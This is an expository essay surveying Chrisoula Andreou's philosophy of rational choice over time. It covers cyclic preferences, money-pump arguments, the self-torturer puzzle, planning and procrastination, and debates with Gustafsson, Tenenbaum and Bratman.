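# Chrisoula Andreou on cyclic preferences, money pumps and choice over time

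## The puzzles Andreou took up and her first papers, 1955 to 2014

Chrisoula Andreou is a philosopher at the University of Utah who works on practical reason, especially on sequences of choices that a person makes over time. She holds that a rational agent's preferences can form a cycle, or leave some options unranked, provided that the agent's choices over time do not add up to a self-defeating result. Decision theorists usually hold instead that a rational agent can rank the available options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Andreou's view draws on a few puzzles, the oldest from 1955, in which someone takes a series of steps that each seem sensible but together lead to a bad outcome.

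### What it takes for preferences to be orderly

To prefer A to B is to favour A over B when comparing the two. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, thought it best to read a preference as a disposition that a person has over a period of time, so that a particular choice is only evidence of it. They set three conditions on a rational ranking of a set of options:

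- If a person prefers x to y and y to z, the person prefers x to z.
- If x and y are equal in preference, and y and z are too, then so are x and z.
- For any two options x and y, exactly one of these holds: the person prefers x, prefers y, or ranks them equal.

The first condition is transitivity, which cyclic preferences violate by forming a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The last condition includes completeness, which requires a ranking of every pair of options. Incomplete preferences leave some pair unranked, meaning that the person prefers neither option but the two are not equally good. Andreou calls preferences that are cyclic or incomplete "disorderly".

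Two options are not necessarily equal just because neither is better. Andreou's survey of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised May 2025), gives the example of Kay, who finds a six-day beach vacation with her children neither better nor worse than a two-month oil-painting course. If the two were exactly equal, adding a seventh day at the beach would make the vacation better than the course. For Kay it doesn't, so the two are not equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Davidson and colleagues anticipated the difficulty, asking whether it makes sense to rank the Venus de Milo against *Don Giovanni*, and answered that their condition covers only sets of options that a person can compare. That is a large concession, since it leaves open what a rational person should do when faced with options she cannot compare.

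### The money pump

The case against cyclic preferences begins with a story that Davidson and colleagues credited to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A department head offers Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the gap in pay is $500, but he prefers the money when the gap is $1,000. So he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Davidson and colleagues first objected that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice, if that means taking an option to which he prefers no other, because he will always prefer another job to the one he takes. The department head then starts charging him $25 for each move to a job he likes better, and the moves lead him back to the job he started from.

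It is not entirely clear what this famous story was meant to prove. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) doubts that the story was meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free, which is the point philosophers now use the argument to make. The term "money pump" dates only from 1965.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a cleaner example. Alex prefers a type A computer to a type B, a B to a C, and a C to an A, and he would pay a dollar to swap any of them for the one he prefers. He starts with a C and $100. He trades the C and a dollar for a B, then the B and a dollar for an A, and then the A and a dollar for a C. He now has a C again but only $97. He preferred each trade to refusing it, and nothing in his preferences stops him from repeating all three.

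### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In that story, Alex does not expect the offers. How much a loop in an agent's preferences harms him depends on how he treats his own later choices. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of treating them.

A naive chooser follows present preferences at each point without considering whether later choices will undo the result. Gustafsson divides such agents into the "myopic", who treat each choice as though it were the only one, and the "naive" in a narrower sense, who pick the most attractive overall plan without considering whether they will later depart from it. The standard money pump can exploit both.

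A sophisticated chooser predicts those later choices and reasons backwards from the last of them. Suppose Alex knows that exactly three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the dealing. At the third offer he would hold an A and $98, and he would trade because he prefers a C and $97. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with a C and $97. He would refuse that offer because he prefers the B and $99 he would already hold. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with a B and $99, which he prefers to the C and $100 he has now. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Gustafsson agrees that foresight blocks the standard pump, though he describes other pumps that work against agents who have foresight.

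A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even when they would now prefer to depart from it. If Alex is resolute, he can settle on getting a B and then turn down the A when it is offered, although he would rather have the A. He doesn't need to predict what he would do with the A afterwards, but he does need some account of why it is rational to pass up a trade he prefers, and that has proved hard to supply.

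### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, found a case that is much harder to dismiss than Alex's, which is easy to put down to silly preferences. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The details here come from the 1994 reprint in Warren Quinn's collection *Morality and Action*. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the man may try out the settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. Then he either stays put or advances one setting. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he can never go back.

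He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, because it feels the same and pays $10,000 more. For the same reason, he prefers each later setting to the one before it, up to 1,000. If his preferences were transitive, preferring 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 would mean preferring 2 to 0, and repeating this step would lead to preferring 1,000 to 0. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would gladly give back all ten million dollars to return to 0. He therefore prefers 0 to 1,000, which makes his preferences cyclic.

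This man gets richer with every step, and nobody is cheating him. Nearly everyone shares his two concerns, money and comfort. Quinn compared him to people who like to eat and also care about how they look.

Defenders of transitivity must find a fault in one of the steps. Davidson and colleagues had already considered chains in which each item seems equal to the next while the first is plainly better than the last. They answered that someone who sees a difference between the ends must hold that some two neighbours differ in value, even if he cannot see which. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy later gave an argument that this is true of the dial, which Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) set out and dispute in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. If the man described each setting many times, in different orders, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and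 the next one 96% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that such differences must appear somewhere, since the two ends of the dial feel different, and that they are evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Once he counts the expected pain, at some point another $10,000 will no longer make up for it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of smoking. Suppose that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Then no damage accumulates, each choice is exactly like the last, and a smoker with stable, transitive preferences must either always smoke or never smoke. Yet a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid the larger risk hardly seems irrational. Arntzenius and McCarthy may still be right about the dial, but the example suggests that a hidden difference in pain is not the source of the problem, because the same conflict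 between the single step and the whole series arises where no such difference exists.

### Keeping to a plan

The obvious advice to the self-torturer is to pick a setting in advance, say 25, and stop there. But when he reaches 25 he will prefer 26, so anyone who gives this advice has to explain why he should not move to 26.

Michael Bratman's explanation starts from the fact that people are planning creatures, who can manage complex projects only if they take their plans seriously. He concludes that a planner is under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan so long as nothing is wrong with it. A planner should also consider how things will look at the plan's end and, other things being equal, should not revise the plan in ways he will regret. If the self-torturer drops his plan to stop at 25 merely because he prefers 26, he will have just as good a reason to drop each later plan, until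 he reaches a setting he finds unacceptable. He should stop at 25 because he will regret going on. Bratman later moved away from the idea that keeping to the plan means acting against one's preferences, and suggested that the rational pressure may instead be to change the preference.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen assess ways of deliberating, whereas most theorists assess single acts. An agent who always chooses the act that best serves his concerns may, over time, serve them worse than an agent who sticks to plans he did well to adopt. If so, they argue, the second agent's way of deliberating is the rational one, and a rational agent will follow it even when it calls for an act he would otherwise avoid.

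Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) challenges this. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. Hypnotists and side bets are not allowed. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking it brings nothing except the illness, and someone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gauthier and McClennen as holding that the rational agent drinks, because he did well to adopt the plan. Such an agent can form the intention and collect the money.

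Others find it absurd that reason could require a day of pointless illness, and they count this result against the theory that implies it. Bratman's concern with regret doesn't support drinking the toxin either, because a person who has the million and pours the toxin away has nothing to regret. So philosophers who agree that the self-torturer should stop still disagree about the toxin. Their disagreement matters because it is about whether a plan can give someone a reason to act after they have already received the benefit of having the plan.

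### Abraham, pollution and procrastination

According to the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Chrisoula Andreou* page, she first took up these questions in 2005, with "Incommensurable Alternatives and Rational Choice" in the journal *Ratio* and an article on harmful addictions and habits in *American Philosophical Quarterly*. Her encyclopedia survey uses a case from the philosopher John Broome to discuss incommensurable options. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. If submitting to God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, Abraham may permissibly set out and, for the same reason, may permissibly turn back at the foot of the mountain. But by then the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son, so these two permissible choices lead to an outcome that is definitely worse than never having left home.

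The case has the same structure as Kay's, with staying at home in place of the longer vacation. It shows that an agent can do badly over time without a loop in his preferences or anyone to exploit him, because a gap in the ranking is enough. Bratman's first requirement fits the case well. Once Abraham has decided to go or to refuse, he should stick to that decision, even though his preferences leave the other course open.

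Andreou's best-known early paper, "Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (2006), applies Quinn's self-torturer puzzle to pollution. The usual analysis attributes environmental destruction to conflicts of interest, in which each party gains by polluting but everyone ends up worse off. Andreou imagines a unified collective, a group that acts as one agent and so has no such conflict. It values a healthy community, but also luxuries whose production or use fills its surroundings with carcinogens. One more day of luxury, perhaps even one more month, brings great rewards and makes no significant difference to anyone's health. The collective therefore prefers one more month, every month, and ruins its health by following "informed and perfectly understandable but intransitive preferences" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

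If Andreou is right, agreements that align everyone's interests would not be enough to stop such damage. Her argument requires each step to be negligible on its own, which is plausible for slowly accumulating pollution. If a single further step would cause a collapse, the agent has an ordinary reason to refuse it, and the puzzle disappears. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) presents the comparison with self-torture, which it credits to Andreou and others, alongside an argument by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. He held that global warming is not his fault, since one drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car does no meaningful harm. His argument concerns one driver among millions, whereas Andreou's example involves a single agent, who has no one else to blame.

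Procrastination has the same structure on a smaller scale. A long-term goal requires some restraint, but at each moment a little more indulgence looks better than starting to hold back. Andreou published "Understanding Procrastination" in 2007 and, with Mark D. White, edited a collection on the subject, *The Thief of Time*, in 2010. In that volume, Sarah Stroud argued that philosophers' work on weakness of will did not already cover procrastination, because some procrastinators neither act against their better judgment nor go back on a resolution.

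### A rival diagnosis

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the planners are wrong about the source of the problem. They trace it to the vagueness of the self-torturer's goals, and their remedy requires no prior plan. Their model is writing a book, which takes a great many moments of work. Skipping any one of them would not keep the book from being finished, and at many of them the writer would rather do something else. But if she skipped all the moments when she would rather do something else, she would never finish the book.

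They derive one requirement and a set of permissions from this. The writer must do enough over the whole period to finish an acceptable book. She may work on it at a given moment even if, considering that moment alone, something else would be better, but she doesn't have to work at any particular moment. A person can therefore be irrational over a year without doing anything irrational in any hour of it, a possibility they call "top-down irrationality". The self-torturer has two such projects, living relatively free of pain and making enough money. The first permits him to stop, while the second rules out stopping at once. He is rational if he stops at any point that satisfies both acceptably.

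This explains a judgment that orthodox theory cannot easily account for. Barry has chronic back pain, and trustworthy experimenters offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, and perhaps he must, even if his pain is already at the level where a self-torturer ought to have stopped. He isn't facing a series of injections, so accepting doesn't threaten his project of living without much pain. If only the outcomes of each step mattered, the one-off offer and the same step within a series would call for the same answer.

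Tenenbaum and Raffman argue against Bratman by imagining a self-torturer who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. He is richer, he cannot tell the difference in pain, and the setting is still acceptable, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. Bratman's answer is that once he passes 25, he has little reason to expect that he will stop anywhere. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational agent has an excellent reason to expect to stop, because the top of the dial is unacceptable. People who break off from writing a memo to surf the web usually stop surfing in time, without having planned the exact second. Tenenbaum and Raffman allow that plans may still be prudent, for instance to save repeated deliberation. In a note they class Andreou's "Temptation and Deliberation" (2006) among the planning solutions, and they believe that their criticism applies to all of them.

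The account gives the self-torturer little help in deciding when to stop. It identifies no best stopping point, and where two vague projects cannot both succeed, it requires only that the agent revise at least one of them. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case for a new theory fails if vague projects are merely instances of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. They had answered that the self-torturer does more than sort pains into bearable and unbearable, because at each step he also has to judge whether the added pain is worth the money. Elson argues that this answer does not extend to most vague projects and does not work for the self-torturer either. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning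 approach and the vague-projects approach incomplete.

They point out that the self-torturer has preferences between pairs of settings but also regards some outcomes as flatly unacceptable. Such categorial appraisals, which place an option in a category like "great" or "terrible", are central to Andreou's later account of instrumental rationality.

### Andreou as surveyor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* mostly reports other people's positions. It covers incommensurable options, intransitive preferences, vague goals, toxin cases and time-biased preferences, such as those of a worker who means to save for retirement but prefers to spend whenever the chance to save comes near. The remedies it lists include making oneself temporarily irrational, arranging outside incentives or constraints (Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast), and Robert Nozick's proposal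 to let one act symbolize the whole series. An earlier version of the entry had no section on vague goals.

Andreou says resoluteness may be the key to escaping these traps if Bratman, or Gauthier and McClennen, are on the right track, but she calls this "a big if" and turns directly to Tenenbaum and Raffman's challenge. In her concluding remarks, she argues that a rational agent must make sure she avoids self-defeating behaviour, and must give her earlier intentions a presumption in their favour only when that is necessary to avoid it. Bratman requires more, because he thinks the pressure to keep to a sound plan is general.

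The concern with self-defeat already appears in the title of Andreou's 2012 paper "Self-Defeating Self-Governance". Her 2023 book takes its title from two other papers of the period, "Choosing Well: Value Pluralism and Patterns of Choice" (2011) and "The Good, the Bad, and the Trivial" (2014).

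## Andreou's revised account of instrumental rationality, 2015 to 2023

Instrumental rationality means choosing in a way that serves one's own ends or attitudes, whatever they are. Decision theorists usually take the relevant attitudes to be preferences, so that a rational agent picks an option to which she prefers no other. The self-torturer can't do that because his preferences form a loop, so wherever he stops, he would rather have another setting. Yet he plainly fails if he stops at 1,000, in agony, but not if he stops somewhere low on the dial.

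Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, says it is very misleading to describe the puzzle as one in which he ends up with something he likes less than what he started with. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, quotes passages from Andreou's 2023 book *Choosing Well* that show her reason. Suppose he sensibly stops at 20. He prefers 21 to 20, so anyone who approves of his stopping accepts that he may settle for an option although he prefers another. They then can't object to 1,000 merely because he prefers 0. Giving 0 a special status because he started there would be ad hoc, since he also prefers 1 to 0. Andreou concludes that if he had nothing but his preferences, every setting in the loop would be equally permissible. Thoma disputes this conclusion.

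### Two kinds of appraisal

Andreou's solution is that people appraise options in two ways. A relational appraisal ranks options against each other, as a preference does. A categorial appraisal places an option in a category such as "great" or "terrible". Both kinds vary from person to person. One person may find a plate of pickled tomatoes great and another may find it terrible, so Andreou does not bring in an outside standard of what is good for the agent. In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, the third chapter of the book, Andreou (2023) argues that theorists have tied instrumental rationality to relational appraisals alone, when it should also depend on categorial ones.

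This helps because categories need not form a loop even where preferences do. At the low settings the self-torturer is comfortable but poor, and he may find his situation bad or merely satisfactory. At higher settings it becomes good or great, then falls back through satisfactory and bad to terrible. Even if he can always find a setting he prefers, he can't always find one in a higher category, because there are only so many categories and he can prefer setting 21 to setting 20 while finding both great.

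Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, turns this into a condition on which options a rational agent may end up with:

- If the agent has some option that no other option outranks, she may settle only on an option of that sort.
- If every option is outranked by another, she may settle only on one that falls squarely within the highest category in play.

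The categories here are the agent's all-things-considered verdicts. Andreou offers the condition as a partial account of acceptability for cases with finitely many ordered categories.

For every setting on the dial, the self-torturer prefers another, so he has to go by categories. Suppose that he would find 0 satisfactory, 20 great and 1,000 terrible. Then 20 is acceptable, although he prefers 21, while 0 and 1,000 are not. Stopping at 20 is a counter-preferential choice, meaning one made despite preferring another available option. If he finds every setting from 15 to 40 squarely great, he may stop anywhere in that range. "Squarely" excludes borderline settings, which he would hesitate to call either great or merely good.

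Whether a setting is acceptable can depend on which categories count. If the self-torturer divided "great" into "great" and "superb", a setting that had been acceptable might no longer be. Budolfson (2024) says in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* that the book's version of the principle covers only the most relevant categories, and only where the agent's ranking of them is not itself cyclic. That limits the difficulty, but someone still has to decide which categories are relevant.

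### Judging the whole series

Applying the condition to one week's choice at a time would not help the self-torturer. As Thoma explains, the borders between categories are vague, and no single step takes him from a setting that is clearly good to one that is clearly only okay. If some step did, he would presumably prefer to stay on the lower setting. So he prefers to move up every time, and his categories never clearly favour staying put.

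Andreou therefore holds the agent accountable for where a series of choices leads. Unless something unexpected happens, the agent should not end up in a lower category than she could have reached. Many decision theorists reject any such requirement. They accept "time-slice rationality", the view that rationality constrains an agent only at a single time. Brian Hedden defended this view in a 2015 book. On that view, how the self-torturer reached setting 400 does not affect what it is rational for him to do there.

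Sergio Tenenbaum, who had earlier written on the self-torturer with Diana Raffman, argues in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) that when an agent's ends make maximizing impossible, she should seek a result that is good enough. Andreou agrees that the self-torturer cannot maximize, but thinks this standard is too lenient. If he never leaves 0, he has a satisfactory result, but he has passed up a great one that he could easily have had. Andreou's condition can also be more lenient than Tenenbaum's. When the only available results are "bad" and "terrible", a bad result is rationally acceptable, even though it is not good enough. A self-torturer who has already gone much too far and can't turn the dial back is presumably in this position, and he should still stop before things get worse.

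### What the money pump proves

The self-torturer's cyclic preferences grow out of ordinary concerns, but a defender of such preferences still has to answer the money-pump argument. In "Cashing Out the Money-Pump Argument" (2016), Andreou examines what the argument assumes. On a common reading, it assumes that it is irrational to end up, through one's own choices, with a dispreferred option. Alex, choosing among three types of computer, prefers another whichever one he ends up with. The assumption therefore makes him irrational even if he loses no money, so the trades add nothing to the argument. On this reading, the argument also begs the question, because defenders of cyclic preferences deny the assumption.

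Johan Gustafsson had noticed in 2013 that the trades were unnecessary if the argument rested on this assumption. He concluded that they should be dropped in favor of arguing directly that it is irrational to choose a dispreferred option, whereas Andreou looks for a more charitable reading of the argument. She also points out that the argument must assume that an agent with rational attitudes never faces a dilemma in which every option is impermissible. If such an agent can face one, proving that Alex must choose an impermissible option would not show that his preferences are irrational.

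It is better to start with the loss itself. Alex ends with the type of computer he began with and $3 less, and one can see that this is foolish whatever one thinks of cyclic preferences. In the book Andreou states the idea as principle P, which Thoma quotes in full: it is irrational to make a choice, or a series of choices, that leads to an option that differs from an alternative in only one respect, when one prefers the alternative in that respect.

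Alex could stop with a C and $100, a B and $99, an A and $98, or a C and $97. P rules out the last because it is the same as the first but with less money. P permits the other three, which differ from each other in both computer and money. If the trading continued, every later stopping point would repeat an earlier one with $3 less. Alex may therefore accept at most two trades and must refuse the third, even though he would rather have a C and $97 than an A and $98. Like the condition on categories, P has to apply to the whole series of trades, because by the third offer he can no longer have the C and $100, and P would give him no reason to refuse if he considered only that choice.

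On this reading, the money pump does not show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Alex can keep his preferences and avoid the loss by sometimes refusing a trade he would prefer to make. The loss reveals a fault in his preferences only if a rational agent always acts on her preferences, which Andreou denies.

Andreou needs P because the loss may not count as a mistake under her categories. Alex may well find a C and $97 as "good" as a C and $100, and Thoma observes that an agent can violate P without leaving a category. P relies on a relational appraisal, but only of a single respect (more money against less), not of the options as wholes. The account therefore has two standards, one for disasters reached by small steps and one for plain waste. P is rather narrow as worded. If the dealer returned the C with a sticker that Alex mildly likes, the outcome would differ from a C and $100 in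 two respects, so P would no longer apply, although Alex would surely still have been foolish.

### Larry's wasted $200

In *Disorderly Preferences*, the book's first chapter, Andreou (2023) defends incomplete preferences in much the same way as cyclic ones. An important difference is that a gap in an agent's ranking usually leaves her with at least one option that no other option outranks, and Andreou's condition then requires her to end up with such an option.

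Andreou disagrees with Tenenbaum most sharply over one of his examples. Larry can become a professional footballer, for which he needs a $200 ball and net set, or a stay-at-home dad, for which he needs a $200 instructional DVD. He finds the two lives incommensurable, and a difference of $200 would not make either one better than the other. He decides on football and buys the ball and net. Ten minutes later he calls the manager of Barcelona to say he is now a stay-at-home dad.

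Tenenbaum grants that the two choices look foolish together, but he denies that Larry is irrational, other things being equal. He holds that each choice was permissible, and that Larry could rationally have chosen to stay at home even if it had cost $200 more than he expected. For Tenenbaum, such changes of mind become irrational only if Larry repeats them until his finances are no longer acceptable.

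Andreou first objects to where Tenenbaum draws that line. If repeated changes of mind took Larry from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one, something would already have gone wrong because, as in a disaster, he would have missed the highest category available. She then argues that even wasting $200 once is a mistake. The self-torturer has an excuse for ending with an outranked option, because all his options are outranked. Larry has no such excuse, because he could have been either a footballer or a father who had spent only $200, and neither of these outranks the other. Instead, he is on his way to being a father who has spent $400, which is worse than being a father who has spent $200.

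Andreou's account fits most people's intuition that Larry has blundered. But it also has the awkward implication that once Larry owns the ball and net, he should play football, because that is the only way to avoid the waste. The $200 he can't get back then determines which of two very different lives he should lead, even though adding $200 to the price of either would not have done so. Economists usually warn against letting money already spent influence a decision. Andreou could answer that Larry has no other reason to choose one life over the other, so he gives up nothing by avoiding the waste.

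### What someone is doing at a moment

Larry's mistake, like the self-torturer's, shows only when one considers several choices together. In *Choosing Well*, a short summary of the book for her university, Andreou warns that ignoring small things can lead to disaster, because big things are made up of small ones. This raises the question of when the agent goes wrong. Tenenbaum gives the answer he and Raffman gave about the unfinished book, that the writer is irrational over the whole period but not at any moment in it.

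Andreou doubts that the writer is beyond criticism at every moment. She distinguishes what a person completes in a moment from what the person is doing at that moment. Someone who turns on the oven may be making a cake, even if she accidentally burns up the kitchen soon afterwards and never finishes the cake. Similarly, a writer sitting in front of a document entitled "book", with several web pages open beside it, may at that moment be frittering away her life. Reading one more page does not prevent her from writing the book, but frittering away her life is incompatible with writing it, and she is doing that now, even if a brush with death next week will turn her into a great scholar.

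Whether a writer is frittering her life away depends partly on how she is disposed to go on. Two writers could spend identical afternoons browsing, and only the one who would not return to work the next morning would be frittering her life away. She can be accountable for this even if she is unhappy about it, just as people are accountable for things they fail to do. Frittering away one's life is a failure of instrumental rationality only if it conflicts with the person's own ends, and Andreou does not assume that it is wrong in itself.

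Andreou offers this as a possibility that should make Tenenbaum's readers hesitate. She accepts his view that an agent's rationality over a period does not simply follow from rationality at each moment within it. She also allows that the longer activity explains the agent's irrationality at the moment, rather than the reverse. But she resists the stronger suggestion that an agent could be rational at every moment and still irrational over the period. If she is right, one can criticize a procrastinator while there is still time to write the book. It may be hard to know when the criticism is deserved, though, because an afternoon of browsing looks the same in either writer.

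### When a plan binds

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Andreou argues that some benefits of cooperation and self-control are available only to agents who can commit to an option they disprefer. She is responding to the suspicion that commitment is either redundant or irrational. If you prefer what you committed to, you didn't need the commitment, and if you don't, you seem to have no reason to follow through.

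Andreou's example of J describes poor self-control without the bias towards the near future that theorists often use to explain it. J wants to be trim enough to fit into size 32 pants, and he cares equally about himself at every time. He still reasons that one bite of brownie will make at most a trivial difference to his appearance, so he might as well enjoy it, and he can reason this way about every bite. Andreou calls people like J "impartially benevolent free riders".

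She also shows how a loop can arise from two orderly rankings. An agent might have 300 options, from eating one brownie bite this month to eating 300. More bites are always better for pleasure and worse for dieting. The agent gives dieting priority unless the difference in weight would be too small for anyone to notice, in which case pleasure decides. The agent then prefers two bites to one, three to two, and so on up to 300, but prefers one bite to 300. Andreou compares this with Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority votes among people with orderly rankings produce a loop. The comparison supports her claim that a loop need not come from confusion or changing tastes.

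J could set up a penalty for himself, but Andreou notes that people who procrastinate may also put off setting one up. If a rational agent can be resolute, the penalty may be needlessly roundabout. She also suspects that Gauthier and McClennen exaggerate the contrast between assessing single acts and assessing ways of deliberating. One can judge an act as a whole or as it unfolds over time, and the same is true of a way of deliberating. She suggests that if one judges both in the same way, the verdicts about the best alternative will not conflict.

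Andreou still favours earlier intentions only where an agent needs them to avoid defeating herself, so her account does not imply that an agent should carry out every plan she was right to make. Bratman requires more than this. Tenenbaum disagrees with Bratman more than Andreou does. In the post *Rational Powers in Action III Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends*, he holds that the supposed special requirements on intentions about the future are either spurious or follow directly from instrumental reasoning about extended action.

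The three views differ on Larry's case. On Andreou's view, his earlier intention to play football does not bind him if he changes his mind before he reaches the shop, because he wastes nothing, but it does bind him once he has paid for the ball and net. Bratman's general pressure to stick with football would apply both before and after the purchase, while Tenenbaum's view leaves Larry free to switch at either point.

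## Objections and replies, 2020 to 2026

Andreou argues that an agent can keep cyclic preferences and avoid the money pump by refusing the trade that would lose them money. An agent could also avoid the original pump by looking ahead, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe one that works even on agents who look ahead.

### A money pump that foresight does not stop

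Wlodek Rabinowicz had published a pump of this kind two decades earlier. In it, the dealer repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. An agent who reasons backwards from the last offer accepts all three and loses money. But to reason this way, he must expect to choose rationally even at points he could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. Someone who had just chosen irrationally might stop trusting himself or do so again, which would make the prediction wrong.

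The newer pump avoids this difficulty. Alex, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, starts with a C and $100 and knows what is coming:

1. The dealer offers to let him keep his C for a dollar. If he pays, the dealing ends.
2. If he refuses, the dealer offers to swap the C for an A at no charge. If he accepts, the dealing ends.
3. If he refuses that too, the dealer offers to swap the C for a B, again at no charge.

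At the third offer he would take the B. So at the second offer he is really choosing between an A and a B, and he would take the A. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between a C that costs him a dollar and a free A. He prefers the C even at that price, so he pays. He could have kept the C and all $100 by refusing all three offers.

Each choice this reasoning recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore need to assume only that Alex stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at points he can reach without a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Alex would then still be rational when he faced the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, he would expect to end up with a B. But he prefers the A on offer, so refusing is not rational and he takes the A. He would rather have paid a dollar for the C than have the A, however,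 so it was not rational to refuse the first offer.

The loss can be large. Suppose a one-cent difference in price never reverses any of the agent's preferences, however much he is already paying. Then, with a longer list of offers, he will pay over $1,000,000 at the first offer for something he already owns.

In a note, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that an agent's preferences are irrational. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson argues that it does.

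### Acting against a preference

The backward reasoning assumes that only Alex's preference between the outcomes still open to him should guide each choice. Gustafsson bases this on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on opportunities he has passed up.

Andreou has to reject separability. At the third offer in the original series of trades, none of the options still open to Alex makes accepting a mistake. Her principle P, which forbids plain waste, requires him to refuse, but only because of an option he no longer has, the C and $100 he started with.

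The newer pump challenges another part of her view. At the first offer Alex can still keep the C and all his money, so P rules out paying the dollar, with no appeal to the past. Andreou has to deny that Alex must act on his preference for a C with $99 over an A with $100, the two outcomes he foresees. On her view he should refuse to pay, and after that he may take the A or the B or keep the C, since none of these is wasteful. He may well finish with an A, having turned down something he liked better. That is a little odd, but he only has to refuse once and does not have to hold himself to anything later.

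In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a similar policy, which he called self-regulation. The agent avoids any option, where he can, that might lead through permissible choices to an outcome he would not have picked from the full list at the start. Gustafsson objects that the argument for paying the dollar applies to this agent too. Ahmed answers, in part, that the agent still escapes exploitation, which Gustafsson considers irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. It seems more relevant than Gustafsson allows, because the loss was supposed to be the evidence against the preferences. If Alex can avoid the loss, the only remaining complaint is that he acted against one of his preferences.

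Gustafsson thinks that complaint is enough. He examines six accounts of how a resolute agent might stick to a plan. The "counter-preferential" account is closest to Andreou's view, and on it the agent carries out the plan although he would prefer not to. Gustafsson objects that a full description of the outcomes includes everything the agent cares about, so a preference between them already takes all of it into account and acting against that preference is irrational. It doesn't help that the plan served the agent's ends when he adopted it, because by the time he wants to depart from it, he prefers an available alternative.

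The other accounts avoid this objection but face others. Gustafsson says that if the agent changes his preferences to fit the plan, this only confirms that something was wrong with the original ones. If the plan makes him unable to depart from it, he can bind himself in a way the original problem did not include. Perhaps he cares about keeping to his plans, or about not being money-pumped, either as one of his ordinary preferences or as a higher-order preference about them. Gustafsson replies that any such concern belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. Once Alex can no longer keep his C for free, that loss is a sunk cost.

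The remaining account requires an agent to follow a plan unless he prefers not to. It bears on the case of Larry, who bought a $200 ball and net and then decided to stay at home with his children. Gustafsson's objection applies directly to this case. Larry does not rank football at $200 above fatherhood at $400. The only reason against fatherhood at $400 was that he could have had it for $200, which is no longer possible. So changing his mind now is not irrational, though it may make the earlier purchase look foolish. Andreou disagrees because she judges the two choices together.

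One can infer an answer to Gustafsson from Andreou's published view. She can deny that preferences capture everything an agent cares about. A preference compares options, but the self-torturer's verdict that setting 1,000 is terrible is not a comparison, and his preferences between neighbouring settings leave it out. This answer works better for him than for Alex, whose loss may be too small to change the category his outcome falls into. For Alex, Andreou has to rely on the claim that his wish for more money applies to the series as a whole, which defenders of separability deny.

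### Plans and micromanagement

It matters, then, how far Andreou's view depends on an agent's ability to carry out plans. The question came up in 2024 in an exchange about her paper "Micromanagement and Poor Self-Control". Andreou argues that in many cases of poor self-control the person is in control but manages herself badly, whereas philosophers have usually explained it as a loss of control to some "foreign force", such as a craving the person does not identify with. A procrastinator, for example, adopts a sensible plan and then keeps second-guessing it, much as a micromanaging boss keeps interfering with the staff. Part of Andreou's remedy is to form habits that leave less to decide.

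Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, tests this on an invented case in which he has 30 days to write a paper and wants to play the video game Zelda. However many days he has played, he would rather play one more, but he would much rather spend the whole month writing than the whole month playing. He plans to stop after ten days, but on day 11 he keeps playing. Williamson doubts that too much deliberation could be to blame. He argues that a rational planner deliberates in light of his plans, so thinking harder should lead him back to the plan. What draws him away must be the pull of the television, and since he doesn't endorse that pull, it is a foreign force after all. Williamson concludes that poor management and loss of control work together.

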